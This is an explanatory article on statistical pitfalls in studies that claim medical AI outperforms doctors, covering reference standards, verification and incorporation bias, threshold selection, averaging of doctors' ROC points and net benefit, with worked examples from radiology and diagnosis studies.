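Other evidence suggests that AI's lead doesn't depend entirely on tidy cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes results from a study of OpenAI's o1 model by Brodeur and colleagues. On 76 real emergency cases, the model gave an exact or very close diagnosis 67% of the time and physicians 55%. On the study's test of diagnostic reasoning, the model scored 97% and physicians 74%. The gap was narrower on the real cases, but the two tasks were scored differently, so the difference may have several causes.

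### What happens at a new hospital

When an AI system moves to another hospital, it encounters a different mix of cases, as well as different scanners and record-keeping habits. Most radiology algorithms do worse on external data, as the previous section noted, but the loss is usually modest. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, compared performance on internal and external data in the 77 studies where this was possible. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the drop was 10% or less in 78% of the studies, but the largest drop was 44%.

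Newer reviews show the same pattern of small average losses and occasional large ones. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), models for diagnosing lupus, an immune disease, had a pooled sensitivity of 92% in studies that tested them only on data from the original source and 90% in studies that used independent data. But the 95% prediction interval for independent data, the range in which the next study's sensitivity should fall, runs from 32% to 99%.

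*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in another country. It also lists a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers.

Sometimes a model probably does worse because the patients are different. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) examined six models, all of which did somewhat worse on independent data, often with the largest drop in specificity. One of them, which detected broken bones, was trained on younger patients and raised many more false alarms when researchers tested it on older people.

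A model that beats experts by five points at the hospital where it was built may not keep that lead at another hospital. Experts may also do worse with unfamiliar patients or equipment, so the only way to find out is to test both there. Few researchers test even the model elsewhere. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found external validation in 21 of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease.

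Testing a model on data from a second hospital doesn't guarantee a realistic case mix. If researchers at both hospitals compared obvious cases with healthy volunteers, the model could keep a near-perfect score at the second hospital and still fail with the patients who come there for diagnosis.

### When readers expect to find nothing

Changing the share of sick people in a test set can also change how the human readers behave. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people who seldom find anything raise their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they report a finding. They then give fewer false alarms but miss more disease, although they are no worse at telling the sick from the healthy.

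In the typical stroke study in the review by Zhou and colleagues, about half the patients had a blocked artery, an unusually high share. Doctors reading such a set soon learn to expect blockages, so they will probably find more of them, and raise more false alarms, than they would on a normal shift. An image-reading program with a fixed threshold is unaffected, because it gives the same scan the same answer however many normal scans came before it. Such a study may therefore understate how many extra cases the software would catch in practice and overstate its advantage in false alarms.

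The formula for positive predictive value can't correct for such a shift in the doctors' threshold. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring doctors during ordinary work, as the MASAI screening trial did, or by slipping test cases into a normal day's scans.

### Are hard cases a fair test?

Researchers can reasonably defend filling a test set with difficult cases, because doctors rarely need help with an obvious broken leg and a test of easy cases would give everyone nearly full marks. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* uses this argument to defend comparing an AI system with 26 radiologists on 300 X-rays. The radiologists had all recently passed the real examination, yet on average they passed only four of the ten mock versions. The researchers concede that their cases were probably harder than the real ones, but say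 that this strengthens the comparison by concentrating on challenging images.

Testing on challenging images is justified if the claim is also about such images, and if somebody can identify them before knowing the answer. A hospital can identify scans that a radiologist has already cleared, so REDMOD's result on such scans is relevant to its use as a second check for pancreatic cancer. But a family doctor can't tell in advance which headache is caused by a rare disease. Microsoft tested its diagnostic tool against physicians on published puzzle cases, and a system that often suggests rare diseases could do well on those but badly in a family doctor's practice.

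The result also depends on whose misses are used to select the hard cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each find 80 of 100 cancers and miss cancers independently of each other. The AI system will find about 16 of the 20 cancers that the doctor missed, so a researcher who tests only on those 20 will report about 80% for the AI system and zero for the doctor. If the researcher tested only on the AI system's 20 misses instead, the doctor would win by the same margin. The two are equally good at finding cancers, and a hospital that used both would find about 96 of the 100. The 16 extra cancers are a strong argument for giving the doctor the AI system, provided that the false alarms are tolerable, but they are not evidence that the AI system is better than the doctor at diagnosis.

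In the Mayo study, the two radiologists were not necessarily the ones who had originally cleared the scans, so their score was well above zero. But radiologists have similar training and tend to overlook similar things, so a set of cases their colleagues missed would still put them at a disadvantage. A fairer test would select hard cases by a rule that doesn't depend on either side's mistakes, such as including every tumour under two centimetres and the harmless lumps and inflammations that resemble one.

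## Who decides what the right answer was?

To fill a test set with small tumours and the harmless lumps that resemble them, researchers need to know which lumps were tumours. They usually ask an expert what a scan shows, but this is a problem when the study is also testing experts against the AI.

Mermel (2021) argues in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that researchers should use the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity only if they have a proper reference standard. That standard should be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that closely tracks what happens to patients. Researchers who compare an AI system with anything weaker should claim only that it agrees with another method, because a system can agree with doctors very often and still be wrong in many cases.

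### Five kinds of reference standard

Studies of medical AI mostly use one of five kinds of standard, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Reference standard | How it settles the answer | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue or laboratory proof | A pathologist examines a biopsy, or a laboratory identifies a microbe | Doctors mostly take samples from people who already look ill |
| Follow-up | Researchers wait to see who turns out to have the disease | Some disease begins after the test, and some never comes to light |
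| Expert panel | Several specialists judge each case, then vote or discuss it | The specialists may all make the same mistake |
| Labels from reports | Software searches doctors' written reports for the names of diseases | Reports leave things out, and the software misreads some of them |
| Grading by a language model | An AI model marks each answer against written criteria | The grader makes errors, and may share them with the system it grades |

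This order has exceptions. Following every patient for two years may be better than taking biopsies from a few, and even pathologists disagree about what a biopsy shows. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on breast biopsies as an example of marked variation between doctors.

For testing claims that AI beats experts, the biggest drop in the quality of the reference standard is from patient follow-up to an expert panel. A biopsy or a later diagnosis can show that a whole group of radiologists was wrong. If the radiologists' majority opinion defines the right answer, an AI system can outscore any one of them but cannot outscore the group.

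A panel's majority opinion can still be very accurate. If seven doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. In practice the figure is probably lower, because doctors with similar training tend to overlook the same things. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for diabetic eye disease that researchers checked against the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists.

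### When the test affects the answer

Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard includes the result of the test under evaluation. This happened in the chest X-ray study in which the radiologists being assessed also helped supply the correct answers.

Verification bias, which is easier to overlook, arises when a test's result affects whether or how anyone checks the case. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and clears 810 of the 900 who are well. All 170 people with a positive result have a biopsy, but only a tenth of the 830 with a negative result do. Researchers who count only the people with biopsies will have 82 ill people, 80 of whom the test flagged, and 171 healthy people, 81 of whom it cleared. They will report a sensitivity of 98% instead of 80%, and a specificity of 47% instead of 90%.

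*Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that the most frequent source of bias in the studies was partial verification, which means confirming the diagnosis in only some patients. Tissue proof was generally available only for lumps that surgeons had removed, so the studies left out patients whose lumps doctors had only watched. Most of those lumps were probably benign. People who monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour have the same problem if they investigate only the alarms.

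In differential verification, everyone gets checked, but by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels that served as the gold standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. A small clot that dissolved without treatment would count as disease in the first group but not in the second. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* counts 48 ways to correct for missing checks, but the corrections depend on assumptions about why some patients went unchecked.

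When researchers test AI on old records, doctors have already decided which patients to check. In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI system each find 80 of 100 cancers, and both find the same 64. If only the doctor's alarms led to biopsies and everyone else is counted as healthy, the records will contain only 80 cancers. The doctor's measured sensitivity will be 100%, while the AI system's will be 80% because it found 64 of the 80. The 16 cancers that only the AI system found will count as its false alarms.

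Real studies reduce this bias by also counting cancers diagnosed later. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI system on 249,402 mammograms from a Danish region, each originally read by two radiologists. The study compared the system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, setting the AI's threshold so that both had a specificity of 97.7%. It counted cancers found through screening and those diagnosed within two years, before the next screening.

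| Cancers | First radiologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Found through screening (1,475) | 1,252 (84.9%) | 1,156 (78.4%) |
| Diagnosed before the next screening (558) | 39 (7.0%) | 117 (21.0%) |
| Total (2,033) | 1,291 (63.5%) | 1,273 (62.6%) |

The first row favours the radiologists because it includes only cancers found after the radiologists' reading led to further tests. Women flagged only by the AI system had no further tests. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI system had a higher sensitivity than the radiologist (35.1% vs 31.5%). Its specificity was still about the same as the radiologist's.

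Both sensitivities fell so far partly because some of the later cancers would not have been visible, or even present, on the original mammogram. The AI system may also have recognized breasts at high risk of cancer instead of early tumours. But the count from the longer follow-up is probably fairer to the AI system than the original count, and Kühl and colleagues suggest that the longer count may be closer to the truth.

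### How the worse reader can get the higher score

A reference standard that is wrong in some cases lowers the score of anyone who gets those cases right. Suppose a standard for a yes-or-no question is right in 90% of cases. An expert is right in 95%, and her errors are independent of the standard's. An AI system trained on labels made the same way as the standard matches the standard's answers 92% of the time, whether those answers are right or wrong.

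| Per 1,000 cases | Expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the standard is right (900 cases) | 855 | 828 |
| Correct answers where the standard is wrong (100 cases) | 95 | 8 |
| All correct answers | 950 (95%) | 836 (83.6%) |
| Answers that agree with the standard | 860 (86%) | 920 (92%) |

The AI system is worse than the expert by more than 11 points, but the researchers see only the last row, so they report that it beat the expert by 6. The expert loses 95 marks for being right when the standard is wrong and gains only 5 for sharing its errors. The AI system gains 92 marks for sharing those errors. More cases wouldn't help, because they would only make the two misleading scores more precise.

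A doctor who never made a mistake would score 90% against a standard that is 90% accurate. An AI system that scores higher must be repeating some of the standard's errors. Researchers can rarely check for this because they seldom know how accurate their standard is.

The example depends on the AI system having learned the labellers' errors. Consistent errors are dangerous because the system can learn them. If labellers make mistakes at random instead, there is no pattern to learn, and a system trained on enough labels can become more accurate than the labels themselves.

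### CheXNet and the labels from reports

In November 2017 researchers at Stanford University announced CheXNet, an algorithm for diagnosing pneumonia. In the university's news story, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) wrote that it could do so "better than expert radiologists working alone". The researchers had trained CheXNet on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' reports for keywords and for phrases that ruled a disease out, rather than from people looking at the images.

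Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, examined 50 images for each label. Of those labelled as pneumonia, 60% could plausibly show it, and 50% met a stricter rule closer to ordinary practice. Of those labelled as emphysema, a lung disease, 86% instead showed subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), and an AI system could learn this error perfectly.

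Better software would not solve the whole problem, because radiologists don't write reports to list everything in an image. A report may say only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or omit a finding that the patient's doctor wouldn't care about. Labels that radiologists choose themselves can be better. MURA is a collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists marked as normal or abnormal during their usual work. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of the X-rays with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints.

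Oakden-Rayner's judgement is an imperfect standard too, since another radiologist might have disagreed. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from each of two other X-ray collections. For about 20% of the images, one accepted the label and the other rejected it.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) compared their model with doctors using new labels from four radiologists on 420 images, rather than the labels from reports. But the same four radiologists were also the doctors being compared with the model. The researchers scored each of the five readers, CheXNet included, against each of the other four in turn, treating the other reader's labels as correct. The score was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. CheXNet scored 0.435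 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442.

CheXNet's labels were therefore among those used to score the radiologists, a clear case of incorporation bias. Surprisingly, this probably raised the radiologists' average score. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever of them counts as correct, so the published averages imply that the radiologists scored only about 0.37 against one another, lower than they scored against CheXNet.

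A more serious weakness is that nobody established which patients had pneumonia. Doctors diagnose it partly from symptoms such as fever and cough, and neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had any information about the patients. The study showed that CheXNet agreed with radiologists more than they agreed with one another, but not that it was better at diagnosing pneumonia.

### When experts disagree

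Low agreement between raters is common. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that two physicians rating the same AI answer often diverge by 30% to 40% or more. A system's score can therefore depend heavily on which physician rates its answers.

One response is to compare an AI system with the full range of expert opinion. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians read 360 conversations between a patient and either a doctor or an AI system playing the doctor, and suggest three diagnoses for each. Several language models did the same. In its simplest form, the researchers' measure divides the AI's average agreement with the experts by the experts' average agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means that the AI agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another.

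Six of the eight models had ratios above 1 when the researchers counted any match among the three diagnoses. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 1.16. The researchers used another program to check whether two written diagnoses meant the same thing. It found about 90% of the true matches, but one example of its work matches pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, which is a different illness.

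A ratio above 1 can be a sign of real skill, but a system that is less accurate than the doctors can also have one. If doctors are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and make independent errors, any two of them agree in 82% of cases, while a system that is always right agrees with each of them in 90%. Now suppose instead that the textbook answer is wrong in 20% of cases, and each doctor independently notices this in 30% of those. Each doctor is right in 86% of all cases, and any two doctors agree in about 92%. A system that always gives the textbook answer is right in only 80% of cases but agrees with each doctor in 94%.

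Kopanichuk and colleagues' measure therefore shows whether an AI system's answers would fit in among the experts' answers, which is useful to know, but not whether they are right. In half of the conversations, two experts acted out a scenario with a known disease, so scoring the models and the seven physicians against that disease would have shown who was correct more often.

AI systems and experts tend to fail on the same cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to identify skin conditions from magnified photographs. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened with about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right.

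The dermatologists were right 66.2% of the time on the easier images and 29.6% on the difficult ones. Kappa, a measure of their agreement with the correct labels on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Poor labels are unlikely to be the main explanation, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images whose label source Cino and colleagues could trace. Some of the photographs were blurred, which accounts for part of the difficulty.

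Dermatologists and a network can fail on the same image but give different wrong answers. Still, if the labels had come from a panel of dermatologists looking at the photographs, many labels would have been wrong, and a network that repeated the panel's mistakes would have scored well. The study could detect these failures because most of its labels came from tissue samples.

### Language models as graders

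A paragraph of advice is harder to grade than a yes-or-no answer, and clinicians can't grade such paragraphs in very large numbers. Researchers increasingly use a language model to do the grading, as Microsoft did for its diagnostic tool. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used this method. In 13 of them, no human expert had checked the model's grading. The others used a median of three experts to check it.

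Tests of language models as judges have had mixed results. The models were good at noticing when something in a clinical note had been added or altered, but did little better than chance at noticing when a fact was missing. In a study of advice about children's health, model judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe, and they agreed with one another more than with the physicians. In an audit of three programs that write up consultations, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

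Clinicians used as the standard for evaluating an AI judge may not agree with each other either. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful, so the system's accuracy depended on whose opinion counted as correct.

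Only some of this disagreement reflects error. A note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or it doesn't, so clinicians who disagree about that can settle it by rereading the note. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of judgement, and for such questions Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting where the judge falls within the range of clinicians' opinions.

A flawed judge does more damage if developers also use it to improve the system. If they keep whichever version scores highest, they will favour versions whose errors the judge misses, much as training on flawed labels did in the worked example. In one study, a change to a model's instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as measured by one judge, but by 13.1 points as measured by a judge from another family of models.

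### Could the AI be right and the panel wrong?

Supporters of AI can use the same arithmetic to defend it. If the standard is a panel of radiologists who are right in 90% of cases, an AI system that is right in 95%, with independent errors, will agree with the panel in only 86%. A radiologist who trained alongside the panel and shares its habits may agree with it in 92% of cases, and so score higher than the AI system while being right less often. Where experts disagree a lot, an AI system that scores lower than a radiologist against a panel may well be more accurate.

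This argument is serious, and the Danish mammograms lend it some support. But people could use it to excuse any poor result, so it needs evidence from a standard that doesn't depend on the panel. The Mayo Clinic study of pancreatic cancer used the patients' later diagnoses as that standard. Where biopsies and follow-up can't provide the answer, researchers can recruit a separate panel and give it information that neither side had, such as later scans or what a surgeon found.

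Checking every case in this way may cost too much. Researchers often recheck only the cases on which the AI system and the original standard disagree, which can make the accuracy estimate worse. In the worked example, they disagree on 80 cases, and the AI system is right in 8 of them. Correcting those 8 would raise its score from 92% to 92.8%, even further from its true accuracy of 83.6%, because the 92 mistakes it shares with the original standard would still count as correct.

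Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers who don't know the AI judge's verdict also check a random sample of the agreements. If the researchers in the example rechecked 100 of the 920 agreements against a biopsy or another reliable standard, they would find about 10 errors. They could then estimate that about 92 of the agreements were shared mistakes, and that the AI system was right in roughly 836 of the 1,000 cases. They would need to recheck the expert's answers in the same way to discover that she was better.

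## What is hidden when sensitivity or accuracy is reported alone?

Once researchers know which of their cases had the disease, they can calculate the sensitivity and specificity of both the AI system and the experts. Press releases and headlines often give only one of these figures. A high sensitivity proves little on its own, because a test that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. It would find at least as many cancers as any radiologist, but its specificity would be zero.

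To show whether AI or human experts perform better, researchers need the sensitivity and specificity of both, at a threshold they fixed before seeing the results. If one group scores higher on both measures, it is better on those cases. If each scores higher on one, they may differ only in how readily they call a case positive.

### When the two figures point in opposite directions

In the Mayo Clinic study of pancreatic cancer, REDMOD had higher sensitivity and the radiologists had higher specificity. Mayo Clinic's announcement omitted specificity. A press release from BMJ Group, the study's publisher, called the model "more accurate than radiologists" but gave specificity only for the model. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* included both figures. The radiologists correctly cleared an average of 92.2% of people without cancer, compared with 81.1%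 for REDMOD. Goenka, the senior author, told Live Science that doctors and the model should work together because the radiologists were less likely to flag a healthy patient by mistake.

The table assumes that the radiologists' figures come from the same 63 patients with cancer and 430 controls as the model's.

| | REDMOD | Radiologists (average of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 63 | 46 | 25 |
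| False alarms, of 430 | 81 | 34 |
| Correct answers, of 493 | 395 (80%) | 421 (85%) |

Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right, and by that measure the radiologists did better than REDMOD. But accuracy is also a poor measure on its own. About 87% of the people in the test set did not have cancer, so someone who called every scan normal would have been right about 87% of the time, more often than either REDMOD or the radiologists.

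A fairer comparison would use a higher threshold for REDMOD, one at which it flagged 7.8% of healthy people, as the radiologists did. Based on its published results, REDMOD would then find roughly half of the cancers, assuming the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width. The radiologists found 39%, so REDMOD's lead would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 10.

Other studies show the same trade-off. In *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses*, a model found 24 of 25 cancers of fatty tissue, while two specialists found 20 and 21. The model wrongly flagged 2 of 70 harmless lumps, while one specialist flagged none and the other flagged one. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* found that software was more sensitive but less specific than two radiologists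 with less than a year's experience. The paper cites three other studies with the same pattern.

*Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* tested several GPT models on scans of patients with esophageal cancer. When the models judged whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes, their sensitivity ranged from 6% to 93% and their specificity from 10% to 96%. The physicians' highest sensitivity was 87%, so comparing only the highest sensitivities would favor AI. But the models' overall accuracy ranged from 34% to 78%, while the physicians' ranged from 58% to 90%.

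Some AI systems outperform clinicians on both sensitivity and specificity, which a change of threshold cannot explain. In the eight studies where Lu and colleagues could compare AI with clinicians at telling pancreatic cancer from an inflamed pancreas, pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 88% for AI, compared with 77% and 80% for clinicians. Lu and colleagues still advise caution, partly because the types of scan and the clinicians' experience varied between studies.

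### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose a program ignores the scans and gives every patient a random score. At any threshold fixed in advance, its sensitivity and specificity should add up to about 100%, as they would for someone tossing a coin. If the researchers instead try every possible threshold on 20 sick and 20 healthy people and keep the one with the highest total, that total will be about 117% on average, for example 60% and 57%. With 200 people in each group, it will be about 106%. On new patients, the total will fall back to about 100%.

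If researchers can choose any point on an AI system's ROC curve after seeing the doctors' results, they can pick a point where a few lucky cases put the system ahead. Doctors don't get this advantage, since they commit to their answers before anyone scores them.

Lu and colleagues' review gives a rough idea of how much reported accuracy can rise when researchers choose the best model after seeing the results. The 28 studies they reviewed contained 76 sets of results, because many studies tested several models or versions. When the reviewers kept only the most accurate set from each study, pooled sensitivity rose from 89% to 91% and specificity from 88% to 90%.

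Researchers sometimes have a good reason to set the threshold on the test data. Kühl and colleagues did so in their Danish mammography study to give the AI system the same specificity as the radiologists, which made the two sensitivities comparable. The study included almost 250,000 mammograms, so chance could have had little effect on the result. According to *Human Versus Machine* (2021), a paper on methods for these comparisons, matching is the most informative of the common approaches, although researchers still choose which one or two points to match. A clinic that used the system would have to set the threshold in advance and might get more false alarms than it expected.

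### How averaging makes doctors look worse

Most studies test several doctors. Summarizing their performance by averaging their sensitivities and averaging their specificities makes the doctors look less skilled than they are.

Suppose two radiologists are equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones, but one flags a scan only when she is nearly sure and the other flags anything slightly odd. An AI system has the same skill. All three lie on the same ROC curve:

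sensitivity = 1 − (1 − false positive rate)^10

| | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who seldom flags | 5% | 40% |
| Radiologist who often flags | 40% | 99% |
| Average of the two radiologists | 22.5% | 70% |
| AI system at the same false positive rate | 22.5% | 92% |

The AI system appears 22 points better than the average radiologist, although it has no more skill than either radiologist. The error arises because the ROC curve bends upwards, so the average of two points on it lies on a straight line below the curve. This favours the AI system because nobody averages the points on its curve. The error grows as the radiologists differ more in their willingness to flag a scan.

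Real doctors do differ in this way. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, one radiologist found 90.4% of the lung nodules, with 1.61 false alarms per scan. Another found 94.3%, with 3.56. (Both commercial AI systems in the study found fewer nodules than either radiologist and raised more false alarms.)

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of studies comparing people with AI reported such averages or figures derived from them. They propose using a method from meta-analysis, in which statisticians combine studies that used the same test at different thresholds. Researchers would treat each doctor as a small study, take the four counts from that doctor's two-by-two table, and fit one summary ROC curve to all the doctors' results. The curve accounts for the tendency of doctors with higher sensitivity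 to have lower specificity. Researchers can compare the area under it with the AI system's AUC, and the curve's margin of error reflects both the number of doctors and the number of cases.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied this method to five well-known studies, reading most of the doctors' results off published graphs. In a 2017 study by Esteva and colleagues, a neural network and 22 dermatologists judged skin lesions. The dermatologists' average point lay below the network's curve, so the network looked better than a typical dermatologist. But only 4 of the 22 did worse than this average. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (plausible range 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the network.

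The method does not always reverse the ranking. For CheXNet, the pneumonia model, it produced an AUC of 0.73 for the radiologists and 0.77 for the model. But the study had only four radiologists, and the plausible range for their AUC was 0.66 to 0.83, so the model's lead is unconvincing. A summary curve also covers thresholds that no doctor in the study used, so part of the area under it is guesswork. In a blog post about the paper, Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that summary curves still underestimate performance in some simulations.

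Plotting or listing each doctor separately often reveals the problem. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a model that examines children's abdominal X-rays for a bowel that has slid into itself. The model's specificity was 81.7%, statistically significantly higher than the three radiologists' average of 77.1%. But two of the radiologists had higher specificities than the model, at 87.2% and 89%, and the third lowered the average with 55%. The model's lead in sensitivity, 81.7% to 49.7%, is too large to have come from averaging.

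Comparisons with an average radiologist are also common in research on pancreatic cancer. PANDA, an AI system for CT scans taken without contrast dye, had a sensitivity 34.1 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's and a specificity 6.3 points higher, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*. Some of that lead may come from averaging the radiologists' results. PANDA also had a specificity of 99.9% in a separate test on the records of 20,530 consecutive patients, so the evidence for its low rate of false alarms does not depend on the comparison with radiologists.

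### Comparing a whole curve with a single point

To compare a doctor's yes-or-no answers with an AI system's AUC, researchers can draw straight lines from the doctor's single point to the bottom left and top right corners of the plot and measure the area underneath. This area equals the average of the doctor's sensitivity and specificity. In the example above, the radiologist who rarely flags would score 0.68, while the AI system, with the same skill, has an AUC of 0.91.

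The same calculation gives the radiologists in the Mayo study about 0.66, compared with REDMOD's AUC of 0.82. The calculation gives REDMOD 0.77 at its one published threshold. About 30% of the apparent gap therefore comes from measuring REDMOD and the radiologists differently.

A finer scale than the experts use can also help the AI system. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients with a burst blood vessel in the brain would later have a poor blood supply there. The model gave each patient a probability, while the specialists chose one of four risk categories. In the main analysis, the researchers showed that in each of three phases of the illness, the model was not worse than the specialists by more than a preset margin. When they sorted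 its probabilities into the same four categories, they could no longer show this for the first phase. The model also gave fewer patients false reassurance, but the researchers attributed this to its tendency to rate patients as high-risk, not to any proven gain in safety.

Some researchers instead ask doctors to score how confident they are, which produces a curve for each doctor. Oakden-Rayner cites a review of 51 imaging studies that all did this. In 31 of them, doctors don't use such scores for the task in practice, and people may judge scans differently when they have to use an unfamiliar scale. It is simpler to fix the AI system's threshold in advance and compare its one point with each doctor's.

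### Long lists of diagnoses

When the task is to name one disease out of thousands, the number of diseases listed works much like a threshold. Some researchers count a case as solved if the right disease appears anywhere in a list of five or ten. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each work on 100 cases, and the doctor lists three diseases per case while the AI system lists ten.

| | Doctor | AI system |
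|---|---|---|
| Right disease listed first | 50 | 45 |
| Right disease in the first three | 60 | 58 |
| Right disease anywhere in the list | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong suggestions in all 100 lists | 240 | 925 |

The AI system wins by 15 cases if the whole list counts, but the doctor wins narrowly when the lists are of equal length. Wrong suggestions don't affect the AI system's score, so a list of every known disease would score 100%. The AI system made 925 wrong suggestions, and a real patient might have to undergo tests for several of them.

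A doctor who is stuck on a hard case may recognize the right diagnosis on a long list, so it is reasonable to credit a tool that offers ideas to specialists for a correct answer anywhere on its list. To support a claim that the tool is better at diagnosis than doctors, researchers should also report how often its first choice was right, and compare lists of the same length from the tool and the doctors.

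Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) avoided this fault in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which tested their diagnostic tool on puzzle cases from a medical journal. They contrast their evaluation with earlier ones that accepted a list of ten diagnoses. They required both doctors and AI systems to commit to one final diagnosis, and added up the cost of the medical tests each ordered.

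### Puzzle cases without healthy patients

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its AI diagnostic tool. The tool correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, while generalist doctors who could consult reference works diagnosed 36%, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) described the tool as "more than twice as accurate" as the doctors on such cases.

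Both percentages resemble sensitivities, because they measure how often each side identified a disease that was present. Nobody can calculate specificity from a test set in which everyone is ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that none of their 304 cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, and that they "could not measure false positive rates".

As in the MIRA study, a tendency to diagnose disease too readily would barely affect the score. The cost of tests counts against a system that orders every available scan, but not against one that names a rare disease in a patient who is merely tired. Suppose 1,000 tired people visit a family doctor and 990 of them have nothing that needs treatment. A system that gave one in ten of those 990 a serious diagnosis would be wrong about 99 people. Microsoft's tool could score 83% on the puzzles whether it did that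 or reassured nearly all of them. Researchers could find out which it does by including cases in which the patient turned out to be well, without telling the system or the doctors how many.

### Net benefit

When one side finds more disease and the other raises fewer false alarms, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. Net benefit makes this decision part of the calculation:

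net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number of people tested

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one case. A doctor who would accept up to ten false alarms to find one more case uses a weight of 1/10, which means acting whenever the chance of disease is at least 1 in 11. Researchers often state this minimum chance, p, instead of the weight, where w = p ÷ (1 − p).

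*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* provides the counts for a real example, in which three AI programs and two human readers examined 3,902 emergency department cases for bleeding inside the skull, which was present in 176. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 cases for the best program, each reader, and a rule that flags every case.

| | Bleeds found | False alarms | Net benefit if w = 1/10 | Net benefit if w = 1 |
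|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI program | 159 | 39 | 39.7 | 30.8 |
| Reader 1 | 152 | 21 | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| Reader 2 | 168 | 17 | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| Flag every case | 176 | 3,726 | −50.4 | −910 |

The program found 7 more bleeds than reader 1 but raised 18 more false alarms, or about 2.6 for each extra bleed. It therefore has a higher net benefit than reader 1 only if finding a bleed is worth more than 2.6 false alarms. Most doctors would put the value well above that, since an untreated bleed can kill. Reader 2 found more bleeds than the program and raised fewer false alarms, so she has the higher net benefit however the two are weighted.

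*Human Versus Machine* recommends a similar calculation, which keeps each doctor as a separate point and finds which doctor or AI model does best for each combination of base rate and how bad misses and false alarms are. In its example on diabetic eye disease, an AI model is the best choice for screening, where misses and false alarms count equally. For patients flagged by the screening, the paper treats a false alarm as five times as bad as a miss, and one of the 15 specialists does best.

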